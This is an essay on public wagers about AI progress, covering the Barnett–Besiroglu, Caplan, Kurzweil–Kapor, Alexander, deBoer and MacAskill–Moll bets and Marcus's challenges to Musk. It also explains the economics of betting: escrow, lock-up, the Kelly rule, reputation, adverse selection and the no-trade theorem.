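An early concession is weaker evidence than a settled bet because it rests on the loser's forecast of the result. In this case, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* shared that forecast. In early 2025, they gave the two men an 8% chance of winning on the original 2026 terms.

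By the end of 2025, two of the conditions had been met, which was enough to prove the concession correct. Google reported a score above 90% on MATH in 2024, and the gold-medal scores of July 2025 met the olympiad condition, since the terms borrowed Christiano's criteria and he accepted the result. AI had almost certainly become good enough for the MMLU and APPS conditions as well, though strictly each required a public document reporting a particular figure. Whether the training-run condition was met depends on estimates, because companies rarely publish what a single run costs.

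The dishwashing robot and the Tesla condition were still unmet. Both depend on reliability in the physical world, but also on whether a company wants to build the system and publish its error rate. A commenter suggested that experts might be able to program the robot in a weekend but never bother. Another asked why the driving condition named Tesla when a rival such as Waymo might reach that standard first. A large machine with vibrating trays and foam padding might also put dishes away without much intelligence. Whether these two conditions are met is therefore weak evidence of how close AI is to being dangerous.

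Losing the bet moved Barnett's forecasts for AGI by very different amounts, depending on the definition. When a reader argued that he should now accept the original claim of danger by 2025 to 2029, Barnett replied that his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He kept this date later because regulation, war and other delays could still hold the technology back.

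### Six exams and one grader

Barnett took the optimistic side of his next bet. Caplan had given ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics and graded it 31 out of 100, a D. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett recalls being surprised that Caplan was so unimpressed. Ten years earlier, a program could rarely produce a coherent answer to an exam question. Caplan was relying on a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. He reckoned that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver.

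*AI Bet!*, which Caplan published in January 2023, sets out the terms of his bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. If the AI earns an A or A− on at least five, Barnett wins $500. Otherwise, Caplan does. Barnett paid his stake in advance.

Caplan grades the exams himself, which would be an obvious conflict of interest if Barnett could not appeal. Barnett can take a flawed exam or an unfair grade to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who may replace that exam with an earlier one. Excluding more than four exams would cancel the bet. Tabarrok had already told Caplan that existing AI could beat most of their economics students, so any bias he has probably favors Barnett.

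Three months later, a reader gave GPT-4 the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave its answers 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected a C that year and a B three years later.

Barnett ran the exam separately and gave GPT-4 a score of 66, trying to copy Caplan's strict grading. The cutoff for an A was 60, so both graders gave it an A, but they agreed much less on the points for individual answers. GPT-4 answered a question about inflation and the minimum wage similarly in the two runs, but Caplan gave it 17 points out of 20 and Barnett gave it 8. A few differences like that could change an A to a B.

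Caplan first suspected contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the AI's training data, because he had posted the exam and his suggested answers on his blog. Friends assured him that GPT-4 had no training data that recent, but he wanted a cleaner test, so he used the midterm for a new course with no earlier exams. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class.

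This made contamination an unlikely explanation, but objections to the grading remained. GPT-4 lost points for not saying that a trial of universal basic income would help show people that the policy is misguided. One reader complained that Caplan was deducting marks for political disagreement. Another wondered whether future AI would score well by learning to flatter the grader.

Caplan admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me" but did not concede, because he still thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That is about right for a strong but imperfect student, since an AI with an independent 90% chance of an A on each exam would get fewer than five A's 11% of the time. Barnett had already paid, so waiting cost Caplan nothing, and he noted that inflation was eroding the value of what he might have to repay. The deadline for the full test is January 2029. Caplan had in effect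 abandoned his claim without conceding the bet, while Barnett still held much of his own claim after giving up an earlier bet.

Readers of the original terms had another doubt, which Tabarrok could not resolve. One argued that passing exams has little economic value and would have preferred a bet on useful work, such as writing marketing copy.

### Two hours with a judge

Some bets depend on human judgement from the start. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each man staked $10,000 through Long Bets, a site for public wagers whose winnings go to charity. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which.

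Turing left many details open, and Kurzweil and Kapor had to fill them in. Under their published rules, each of three judges interviews one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people. A committee on which both bettors are represented chooses the judges and the human candidates.

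In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that a language model had passed a Turing test. Participants chatted with a person and a model simultaneously for five minutes, then judged which was the human. When the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. This comes close to a prediction in Turing's paper, which also imagined five minutes of questioning.

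The 2025 result does not win Kurzweil's bet. His judges have at least two hours rather than five minutes, so they can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new or wait for it to break character. The participants in 2025 were students and people recruited online, while the bet's committee can pick judges who know how language models fail. The judges' skill has mattered since 1991, when a simple program won the first Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, partly by imitating human typing errors in front of inexperienced judges. Only a test under the agreed rules would show whether a model that fools most people for five minutes can also fool an expert for two hours.

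### A llama with a bell on its tail

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that image generators would soon learn to follow complicated descriptions. The best-known one, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, tended to draw the right objects in the wrong arrangement. A commenter called Vitor thought fixing this would require something close to full human intelligence. They bet $100 on whether image generators would achieve compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a description correctly.

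*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet on AI image generation. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, including a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail and an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct "in every particular". If the bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

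That September, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He counted three successes by Google's Imagen: the llama, a cat in a top hat, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He accepted one robot as a farmer because it wore a little hat.

Commenters protested, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, asked his professional evaluators to judge the images. They accepted only the cat, and Alexander withdrew his claim. The bell looked more like a globe, the robot did not look much like a farmer and the basketball was more orange than red.

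In January 2024 Chen's team gave DALL-E 3 two out of five, one short of a win. Traders on a prediction market had estimated a 62% chance that Chen would find a winner by the end of 2023, and some were furious. In December 2024 *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* scored Google's newer model at four out of five, while Alexander gave pictures from the same model three. By June 2025 ChatGPT could draw all five scenes on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

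The rule left a lot to luck. A model that draws a scene correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. With the same skill on all five prompts, it would win the bet about 77% of the time. The ten-picture cutoff could also count against a model. Google's PARTI got two prompts right in 2022, but its third success came in the eleventh picture, one too late to count. Alexander later thought the evaluators had been right about the early models, which were getting some scenes right by coincidence.

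In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had strong grounds for saying he won on the bet's specific terms, but objected to treating the result as proof that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander's own post contains some evidence for this objection, since the winning model still made mistakes when he asked it for a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. Alexander attributed the mistakes to a limit on how much the model could keep track of at once. The bet could not show whether his explanation or Marcus's was right, because all five prompts were short.

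### Betting on economic statistics

In February 2026 the writer Fredrik deBoer tried to avoid arguments of this kind by offering Alexander a bet on the economy. He argued, as quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, that terms such as AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly", whereas economic indicators are "more-or-less objective and measurable". If AI is about to transform everything, its effects should be visible in those indicators.

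DeBoer would win if the American economy still looked normal on 14 February 2029, which he defined as meeting 17 conditions. He would lose if any one of them failed. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces the conditions. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%. Total output, adjusted for inflation, must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level. Other conditions cover wages, share prices, profits and inequality.

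The ranges look generous to deBoer. Output could grow by 10% a year for three years, far faster than any rich country normally grows, and the economy would still count as normal. He told Kling in a comment that he had struggled to find thresholds that a disaster unrelated to AI would not cross. Unemployment reached about 15% during the pandemic in 2020, so with a lower limit another pandemic could make him lose the bet. But at 18%, AI could put millions of people out of work and he would still win.

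DeBoer has to be right about all 17 conditions, which works against him. If each had an independent 97% chance of holding, the chance that all of them would hold is only 60%. Kling thought most of deBoer's benchmarks might well be breached within six to eight years, but gave him about a 60% chance of winning over three. The Manifold market stood at 61%.

Readers quickly found the weakest condition, which is that no "BLS occupational category" may lose half its jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the American agency that counts jobs, groups them into a few broad categories and also into hundreds of narrow occupations. AI could plausibly halve a small occupation, such as interpreters and translators, without much effect on the economy. Traders on a related Manifold market, *Will the US economy still be normal*, gave this condition a 71% chance of holding, against 86% for the one on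 output. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, would have taken deBoer's side on every condition but this one.

One Manifold trader refused to bet because deBoer could win during an unprecedented boom, which would support Alexander's view of AI, and Alexander could win if one small occupation collapsed in an otherwise ordinary economy. The individual statistics were mostly objective, but the rule for combining them made the result hard to interpret.

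The offer does not seem to have led to a bet. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a brief summary of an interview, reports that Alexander wanted ten years instead of three and that the two had not settled the matter. DeBoer took this as a retreat from an extravagant prediction. It may also have been a real disagreement about timing, since a person can expect enormous changes from AI, but not by 2029.

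### Precise terms or a trusted judge

That August, a group of economists and AI researchers agreed to settle a bet with a single statistic. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms between the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho on one side and William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on the other. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises to at least 15% above its previous peak within about a year. His side stakes $60,000 against $240,000, so its break-even probability is 20%.

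Most of the document deals with ways the growth figure could be misleading. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak because an economy that shrinks by 15% grows by almost 18% when it fully recovers. They count only human beings in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. They name the data series, and if a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the government's third estimate. Later revisions cannot reopen the bet. If the government abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides, though the bettors have not yet chosen one.

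These terms leave little to argue about, but they do not mention AI. Growth of 15% from any cause would win the bet for MacAskill's side. If AI could do most human work by 2033 but regulation or slow adoption held growth to 8%, Moll and Ho would win. The bet is therefore a good test of explosive growth but a poor test of what AI can do. The bettors apparently wanted to test growth, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to test how near dangerous AI was, but wrote terms mostly about exam scores.

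Bettors who want to stay closer to a claim about ability need broader words, which someone then has to interpret. Marcus and Brundage's panel will have to decide what makes a discovery "Nobel-calibre", and its members may disagree as widely as the people who scored Alexander's pictures did. Broad wording also lets each side argue for the interpretation that would win them the bet. Alexander accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer when he stood to win $100 and some public credit, but outside evaluators did not.

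Neither problem goes away completely, but a little more work beforehand could have improved both bets. Barnett learned how easy MATH was from an afternoon's reading, two or three months after he had bet on its difficulty. Alexander and Vitor already had dozens of flawed pictures from DALL-E 2 when they agreed their terms. They could have asked Gwern to mark a few of them first, to learn how strict "in every particular" would be.

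## Why a bet with positive expected value may be declined

Even when a bet's terms are clear, a person who expects to profit from it may decline, because the expected value leaves out several drawbacks.

Suppose a bettor is 70% sure that an AI system will pass some test within four years, and someone offers her an even-money bet of $1,000. Her expected gain is 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $1,000, or $400. Whether the bet is worth taking also depends on where the stakes are held for four years, whether the loser will pay, how long the terms take to write, and how much she can afford to lose. She may also care more about winning or losing in public than about the money.

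### Escrow and handshakes

Lock-up means that a bettor can't earn a return elsewhere on her stake until the bet resolves. It is most costly when both bettors put their stakes in escrow, where a third party holds them. Suppose a bettor puts $1,000 in escrow for four years and has a 70% chance of collecting $2,000, for an average payout of $1,400. If she could earn 7% a year on other investments, each dollar would grow to $1.31 in four years, so she would need to invest $1,068 today to have $1,400 then. Her side of the bet is therefore worth $1,068 now, which is an expected gain of $68 over her stake.

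The two could instead keep their money until the bet is settled. She then gives up no investment return, but her counterparty might not pay if he loses. If she puts the chance of that at 10% and would pay her own debt, her expected gain in four years is 0.7 × 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $1,000 = $330, worth $252 today.

| Arrangement | Expected gain in today's money | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
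| Settled at once | $400 | 50% |
| Handshake, loser certain to pay | $305 | 50% |
| Handshake, 10% chance of default | $252 | 53% |
| Escrow that pays 4% interest | $249 | 56% |
| Escrow without interest | $68 | 66% |

In this example, a handshake bet is better than interest-free escrow unless the chance of default is above 44%. This result assumes she could otherwise earn 7%, which shares might return but don't guarantee. If her alternative is a savings account at 4%, the escrowed bet is worth $197.

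With escrow, two people also have to disagree more before a bet is worthwhile for both. Her counterparty loses the use of his $1,000 as well, so he needs to be at least 66% sure of winning, which means giving the event a probability of at most 34%. Two people who think the event is 60% and 40% likely could both expect to gain from an even-money handshake bet, but they would both expect to lose if the same bet were held in escrow.

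Even respectable people may default on a bet. One of Levy's four opponents in the chess bet never paid his share, which was a fifth of the money. Manifold's *Peer bets*, a design for bets without escrow, relies on shame to deter default. The site would publish the name, and probably the email address, of anyone who failed to pay within a week, but it would not cover the loss. Its designers expected such bets to become the main way to trade on questions more than a year away, including AGI. Shame may not be enough for a bet that lasts decades, since either side could die or disappear. *Practical ways to actualize our beliefs into concrete bets* suggests an irrevocable trust, but that would lock up the money again.

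### Lock-up in long bets and markets

Barnett and Besiroglu offered their 2030 bet at 3:1 odds. One reader objected to tying money up for eight years "for a measly 33% return", less than he expected from an index fund.

Winning the bet would turn the $1,500 that Helm-Burger staked into $2,000 by January 2030, a return of just under 4% a year. At 7% a year, the same money would grow to about $2,530. If the stakes had gone into escrow, even someone certain of winning would have done better to invest. But the offer did not require escrow, so an opponent could leave the $1,500 in an index fund and collect another $500 if he won. The complaint is therefore a good argument against putting an eight-year bet in escrow, but not against this offer.

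Bettors on Long Bets, the charity betting site that hosts Kapor and Kurzweil's wager, pay in advance and so give up what the money could earn elsewhere. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, jefftk compares betting there with using a donor-advised fund, an account in which money already promised to charity can grow. Someone 60% sure of winning does better with the fund if the bet lasts more than six years. The limit rises to 16 years for someone 75% sure and 32 years for someone 90% sure. By these figures, Kapor and Kurzweil's 27-year bet makes financial sense only above a confidence level somewhere between 75% and 90%. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern ranked the site's open bets by expected value, after allowing for what the money could earn in the stock market. He concluded that the site was a poor way even to raise money for charity.

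Traders on an exchange pay in advance too, and locking up their money can distort prices as well as discourage trading. Suppose a "yes" contract that resolves in two years costs 7 cents, and everyone knows the event won't happen. Buying "no" at 93 cents earns a certain 7.5% over the two years, but a savings account at 4% earns 8.2%. Nobody has a reason to push the "yes" price down, and an observer may think the event has a 7% chance of happening.

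Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested how much this matters with simulated traders. Each market had ten traders, all run by the language model GPT-5.2. Each trader had $10,000 and some private evidence about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. They could trade on the event or put their money in a safe investment or a riskier one. They held 75% of their wealth in the market when the event was four days away, but 17% when it was two years away. Prices were only 0.72 percentage points less accurate at the longer horizon, although the theory predicted a bias of about 6 points.

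Maresca then paid the traders interest on their contracts, as Kalshi has done since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. With interest, the share of wealth in two-year markets rose to 62%, and the markets regained about five sixths of the lost accuracy. The simulation probably understates how many people stay away. In a pilot, traders told to be cautious rarely entered the market, so Maresca left them out. Language models may also trade more rationally than people do.

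### Repeated short contracts

Barnett and Besiroglu had expected the complaint about waiting and offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts. Besiroglu had already described the method in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), posted under his first name, using five-year periods as his example.

Two people bet on a distant question. At the end of the period, each sends a current probability to an intermediary, who announces both at the same time. Either bettor may then end the bet, and the average of the two probabilities works much like a closing price. Suppose they bet $1,000 each at even money and later report 80% and 60%. If the payout exactly matches the 70% average, the "yes" bettor receives 70% of the $2,000, a gain of $400, without waiting for the question to be resolved.

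Each bettor has a reason to exaggerate when reporting his probability. Besiroglu would therefore require each to accept a further bet at his own reported probability, with the other bettor choosing the side. A bettor who believes 60% but reports 20% may then have to sell a contract for 20 cents when he thinks it is worth 60. The further bets have to be fairly large compared with the original, or lying would still be profitable. If neither bettor ends the original bet, they repeat the procedure after another period.

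The method shortens the lock-up. At 7% a year, a stake held for two years misses 14% growth, compared with 69% for one held from April 2022 to January 2030. But it pays people for a change in opinion, and the commenter MichaelStJules pointed out that the average can move when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose two people bet at 50% but privately believe 90% and 45%. If they learn nothing for two years and then report honestly, the average of their probabilities is 67.5%, and the first bettor collects $350. Besiroglu replied that in any bet, the person who gets more favourable odds has the higher expected return. That is true, but in an ordinary bet that person must still be right about the event to collect.

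Another commenter, Dagon, doubted that the reports would converge on the truth, since people who bet against each other often think the other is irrational. He preferred to look for near-term events on which the two disagree. MichaelStJules suggested betting on how a busy market's price, or a Metaculus forecast, would move over a few years. The wait is still short, and the bettors no longer set the "closing price" themselves, provided enough people trade or forecast to make it hard to manipulate.

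### The cost of agreeing on terms

Negotiating a bet also takes time. If the bettor in the example values her time at $30 an hour, a little over two hours of negotiation uses up the $68 she expects to gain from the escrowed bet, and about eight hours uses up the $252 she expects from the handshake bet.

Bets about AI take a long time to write because so many details can go wrong. Barnett and Besiroglu wrote detailed terms, but Barnett later found that he had handled the inflation adjustment carelessly. Some readers also wanted him to argue for his view of AI, not just bet on it. He answered that this would discourage betting, since people would have to spend many hours setting out their views every time they offered a bet.

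Negotiating a bet takes about as long for $100 as for $100,000, so a larger stake makes the time more worthwhile, but it also gives each side more to lose.

### Risk aversion and the Kelly rule

Most people are risk-averse, meaning they would rather have a sure sum than a gamble with the same average payoff. Losing $1,000 usually hurts more than gaining $1,000 helps, especially for someone with little money. A common way to model this is to value wealth by its logarithm, so that every doubling counts equally.

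If we ignore the four-year delay, the example bet has its full expected gain of $400. Under the logarithmic model, someone with $50,000 should value the bet the same as a guaranteed $392. Someone with $2,000 should value it at only $158, and someone with $1,200 should decline it, because a loss would leave her with $200.

The Kelly rule uses the same logarithm to choose the size of a stake. It gives the fraction of a bettor's money that would make it grow fastest over a long series of similar bets:

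f = p − (1 − p) / b

Here p is the probability of winning and b is the amount won for each dollar staked. At even money b is 1, so someone with $10,000 who is 70% sure of winning should stake 0.7 − 0.3, or 40% of her money, which is $4,000.

This is a very large stake, and it is right only if the bet settles quickly and her 70% is exactly right. Suppose the money sits in escrow for four years at no interest. A win then earns a profit of 53 cents in today's money for each dollar staked, and the formula gives 0.7 − 0.3/0.53, or about 13%. If she also lowers her probability from 70% to 65%, the stake falls to zero. Few people can tell a 70% chance from a 65% chance when the question is what AI will do in four years.

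Overestimating the probability of winning can lose a bettor money even without lock-up. If her real chance is 60%, each even-money bet still has a positive expected value. But if she keeps staking 40% of her money on such bets, her money will slowly shrink, because a 40% gain doesn't make up for a 40% loss and she doesn't win often enough to cover the difference. The formula also assumes that she can recover from a loss by making many other, unrelated bets. Someone with five bets on AI progress may lose them all because of one surprise. Cautious bettors therefore stake much less than the formula gives, and the expected profit from a sensible stake on one uncertain event may not justify the hours spent on the terms.

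### Reputation as a stake

For people who write or speak in public, a bet's effect on their reputation can easily outweigh the money. In early 2016, the journalist Steve Pearlstein bet Bryan Caplan $50 at even money that Ted Cruz would win the Republican presidential nomination (Caplan, 2016). Betting markets gave Cruz about a 10% chance, so a winning $50 bet there would have earned Pearlstein about $450 instead of $50. Caplan's readers wondered why Pearlstein had not used a market. One suggested that he was paying for publicity, because Caplan would write about the bet and link to his work. Another doubted that someone who sells his judgement wants to be introduced as the loser of a bet.

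People who offer public bets about AI may want attention or fear for their reputation. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer says openly that he wants attention. He felt that other writers ignored sceptics and that a wager was the only way left to make them take scepticism seriously. A few months after offering his bet, Barnett worried that people would treat a loss as proof that he was deeply wrong, and that his credibility would "blow up". A reader reassured him that making the bet was virtuous and that few people had been willing to take the other side.

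Barnett had some reason to worry. Someone who has only said that AI progress will be slow can later explain what "slow" meant, but naming seven tests and a date removes that option, even if the tests turn out to be poor measures of the claim.

Reputation can reverse the decision in the example. Suppose the bettor would pay $500 to avoid losing in public and values a public win at $100. Reputation then changes the bet's value to her by 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $500 = −$80. The escrowed bet is no longer worth making, although the handshake still is. The change could be positive for someone who needs an audience more than she fears embarrassment.

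### The challenge to Elon Musk

The best-known unaccepted bet on AI began at the end of May 2022, when Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet. *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* lists five things that Marcus expected AI to be unable to do in 2029. Three of them later appeared in his bet with Brundage: following a film, writing long bug-free programs and converting mathematical proofs. The other two were answering questions about a novel reliably and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five. Two years later Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, since three separate systems would not be general.

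The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts soon raised the total to $500,000. Wadhwa called it an even-money bet in an article for Duke CE. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the foundation behind Long Bets, offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's. A week after the first offer, Musk had not replied.

In April 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not. Marcus wrote in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh had raised the offer to $10 million. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no answer.

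On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that this is the old prediction with a later date, and says that Musk ignored a $1 million offer both times.

### What a refusal shows

*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) argues that Musk should take the bet if he believes what he says, and otherwise admit that his forecasts are offhand hunches. It calls the stake "chump change" for him. Losing $500,000 out of $100 billion is like losing 50 cents out of $100,000. Risk aversion cannot explain Musk's silence, and he could easily afford to have the money locked up or to lose it to a default.

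But the possible gain is just as trivial. If Musk were 70% sure of winning, his expected gain would be $200,000, or 20 cents on the same scale, and few people would spend an afternoon negotiating for that. His only real stake would be his reputation, and he had more to lose than to gain, since a loss would be news around the world and a win would bring only money he would not notice and attention he already has. These reasons to ignore the offer would apply whether or not he meant what he said.

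Marcus gave another reason. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, written a few days after his 2024 offer, he said that in Musk's place he would not take the bet either. He understood Musk to be claiming that AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do, so a single counterexample would make Musk lose. Marcus meant this as a criticism of the prediction, but it also shows how someone could sincerely expect AI to be smarter than people in some general sense, yet refuse a bet he would lose if the best novelists still wrote better novels than AI.

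Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he was insincere. Suppose that a sincere forecaster in his position would ignore such a challenge 90% of the time, and an insincere one 99% of the time. An observer who began with even odds should end up 48% confident that Musk is sincere. If Musk had accepted, that confidence would have risen to 91%. These percentages are invented, but accepting is stronger evidence than silence whenever most people would decline whether or not they were sincere. Repeating the offer in 2024 and 2026 adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same reasons for ignoring it probably applied each time.

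People without Musk's money or fame also decline bets that look good to them. One reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer went through all seven conditions and predicted that at most one would be met by 2030. Helm-Burger invited him to bet on it at 3:1, risking one dollar to win three. The reader replied that he was not interested in betting money. His forecasts were detailed and he had little to gain by inventing them, so a dislike of betting seems a better explanation than insincerity.

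Few of the many readers who said they expected AGI soon accepted the original offer, which is harder to explain. One commenter suggested that people's actual beliefs might differ from their stated ones. Barnett was also surprised, because he had come to think the terms strongly favoured his opponents, but he thought most readers had not looked closely enough at the tests to notice. Some also expected money to be worth little to them if they won. Others disagreed about whether the stakes were large enough to be meaningful. One called $1,000 "no skin in the game", and another replied that $1,000 would at times have been nearly lifesaving for people he knew.

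Refusing a bet is stronger evidence that someone doubts their own claim when they could easily get around their objection to the bet and don't. Someone who dislikes the terms can propose others, as Alexander reportedly did when he asked deBoer for ten years instead of three. Someone who dislikes gambling can publish a probability. Musk could have done either in a single post, but according to Marcus he did not respond at all. This is a fair reason to give Musk's predicted dates less weight, though a better reason is that some of them have already passed without the predictions coming true.

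### Charity, credit and standing offers

Betting for charity helps people who are uncomfortable taking an opponent's money, and makes a loss easier to bear for someone who would have given the money away anyway. If the bettors have to pay in advance, their money is still locked up until the bet is settled, as the Long Bets calculations show. Betting for charity also makes the odds harder to interpret, as in Marcus and Brundage's bet.

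Betting for recognition instead of money, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did, means that no funds are tied up, no one can fail to pay, and no one's savings are at risk. The two men still had to agree on terms and risk their reputations. Observers also have to trust that the two stated their probabilities sincerely, since neither would have lost money by exaggerating.

A standing offer makes it easier to find a counterparty. Vasco Grilo, who is sceptical of short timelines, has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against them or "what they supposedly imply". In a 2025 discussion of whether AGI would arrive by 2030, he invited another participant to propose a bet about global catastrophes, unemployment, economic growth or energy use. With such a wide choice, someone who expects AI to change the world soon can pick the measure he thinks will change first, so he cannot easily blame the terms if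 he refuses. The two sides would still have to negotiate the details, and Grilo risks betting against people who know something he does not.

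## How an opponent's private information can stop a trade

Anyone may accept Grilo's standing offer to bet against short timelines, but most people who reply will think the terms favour them, and some may think so because they have seen something Grilo hasn't. This is an example of adverse selection, the tendency for the people most willing to trade with you to know something you don't.

Lock-up and negotiation reduce the value of a good bet, but adverse selection is a reason to doubt that the bet was good at all. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction markets for the flu* (2005) advises traders to always ask why they think they know more than the person on the other side, and points out that not everyone in a market can be right to think so.

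### A buyer, a seller and a price of 60 cents

Suppose two people are considering a contract that pays $1 if an AI system passes some test this year. Both initially put the probability at 50%. Each then receives a private signal, such as a tip from a friend who has tried the system, and each signal is independently 70% likely to be right. One of them receives a "yes", so her probability rises to 70%. If she buys the contract at 60 cents, she expects to gain 10 cents.

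He then offers to sell it to her at 60 cents. If his signal had also been "yes", he would value the contract at 70 cents and would not sell, so she infers from his offer that his signal was "no". Her "yes" and his "no" are equally reliable, so they cancel out and her probability returns to 50%. She would now expect to lose 10 cents by buying, so she withdraws.

Changing the price does not help. He infers from her wish to buy that her signal was "yes" and raises his estimate from 30% to 50%, so he will not sell for less than 50 cents. She will not pay more than 50 cents, and at exactly that price neither expects to gain.

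Her original 70% was not a mistake. It was an average over the two signals he might have received:

| His signal | Chance, given that hers is "yes" | Value of the contract | Would he sell at 60 cents? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" | 58% | 84 cents | No |
| "No" | 42% | 50 cents | Yes |

The average value is 70 cents, but she can buy from him only when the contract is worth 50.

### From agreeing to disagree to the no-trade theorem

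The two people in the example have a common prior, meaning they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two such people update by Bayes' rule and their probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because it requires each person to know the other's probability, to know that the other knows this, and so on without end.

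Aumann's theorem does not require the two to show each other their evidence. If she says "70%" and he says "30%", each can work out the other's signal, and both move to 50%. Econlib (2015) quotes Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) applied similar reasoning to trade. Its no-trade theorem assumes that traders are rational, that they agree on how to interpret each signal, and that it is common knowledge that all of them find a proposed trade acceptable. It also assumes that they have already made every trade that would benefit them for reasons other than private information, such as insuring against a loss or raising cash. Under these assumptions, new private information gives them no reason to trade, and if they dislike risk even slightly,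 they will not trade at all.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the signals arrive and everyone can see that some trade would benefit them all. The traders could have agreed in advance to make this trade whenever that situation arose, and all of them would have expected to gain. But by assumption, they had already made every trade of that kind. In the 60-cent example, the buyer would have had to agree in advance to pay 60 cents whenever her signal was "yes" and the seller's was "no". She would have refused, because the contract is worth 50 cents in those cases.

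According to a footnote in the paper, the economist Milton Harris named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's joke that he didn't want to join any club that would accept him as a member.

Sometimes the reasoning takes more steps. Milgrom and Stokey describe an even-money bet of one dollar between two people, here called Ann and Bob. There are five possible situations, and the actual one is situation 3, where the bet is fair. Ann cannot tell situation 3 from situation 4, which favours her, and Bob cannot tell it from situation 2, which favours him, so each puts their own chance of winning at two thirds.

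Bob's information alone would lead him to accept in both 3 and 4, but Ann also has to consider what he would infer from her own acceptance. In situation 4, Bob's information would not rule out 5, where Ann would know that the odds were against her and would refuse. If she accepted, he could conclude that they were in 4, where he would probably lose, so he would refuse. Since Bob does accept, Ann can conclude that they are in 3 and that she has nothing to gain from the bet.

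### How a price can move without a trade

Information can still change the price when nobody trades on it. If both people in the 60-cent example have "yes" signals, neither will sell at 60. Each can infer the other's signal from the refusal, and both will then value the contract at 84 cents.

Public news can also move a price without any trades. Suppose the price is 50 cents when a laboratory publishes a result that everyone considers four times as likely if the system will pass the test as if it will fail. Everyone's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, so traders cancel their old orders and post new ones at around 80 cents. On a real exchange, a fast trader might buy from a few of the old sell orders first, but the price would move without those trades. The price in a market with little trading may therefore still reflect the latest evidence.

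Suppose the buyer had paid $500 for a private evaluation that gave her the "yes" signal. She cannot recover that money if other traders raise their prices to 70 cents as soon as she tries to buy. To break even, she needs to buy 5,000 contracts at 60 cents from people who are selling for reasons other than bad news.

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that this problem leads to a contradiction. If prices revealed everything that informed traders knew, nobody would pay for information, because they could get it free from the price. But then prices would reveal nothing and someone could profit by investigating, so neither fully revealing prices nor uninformative ones can last.

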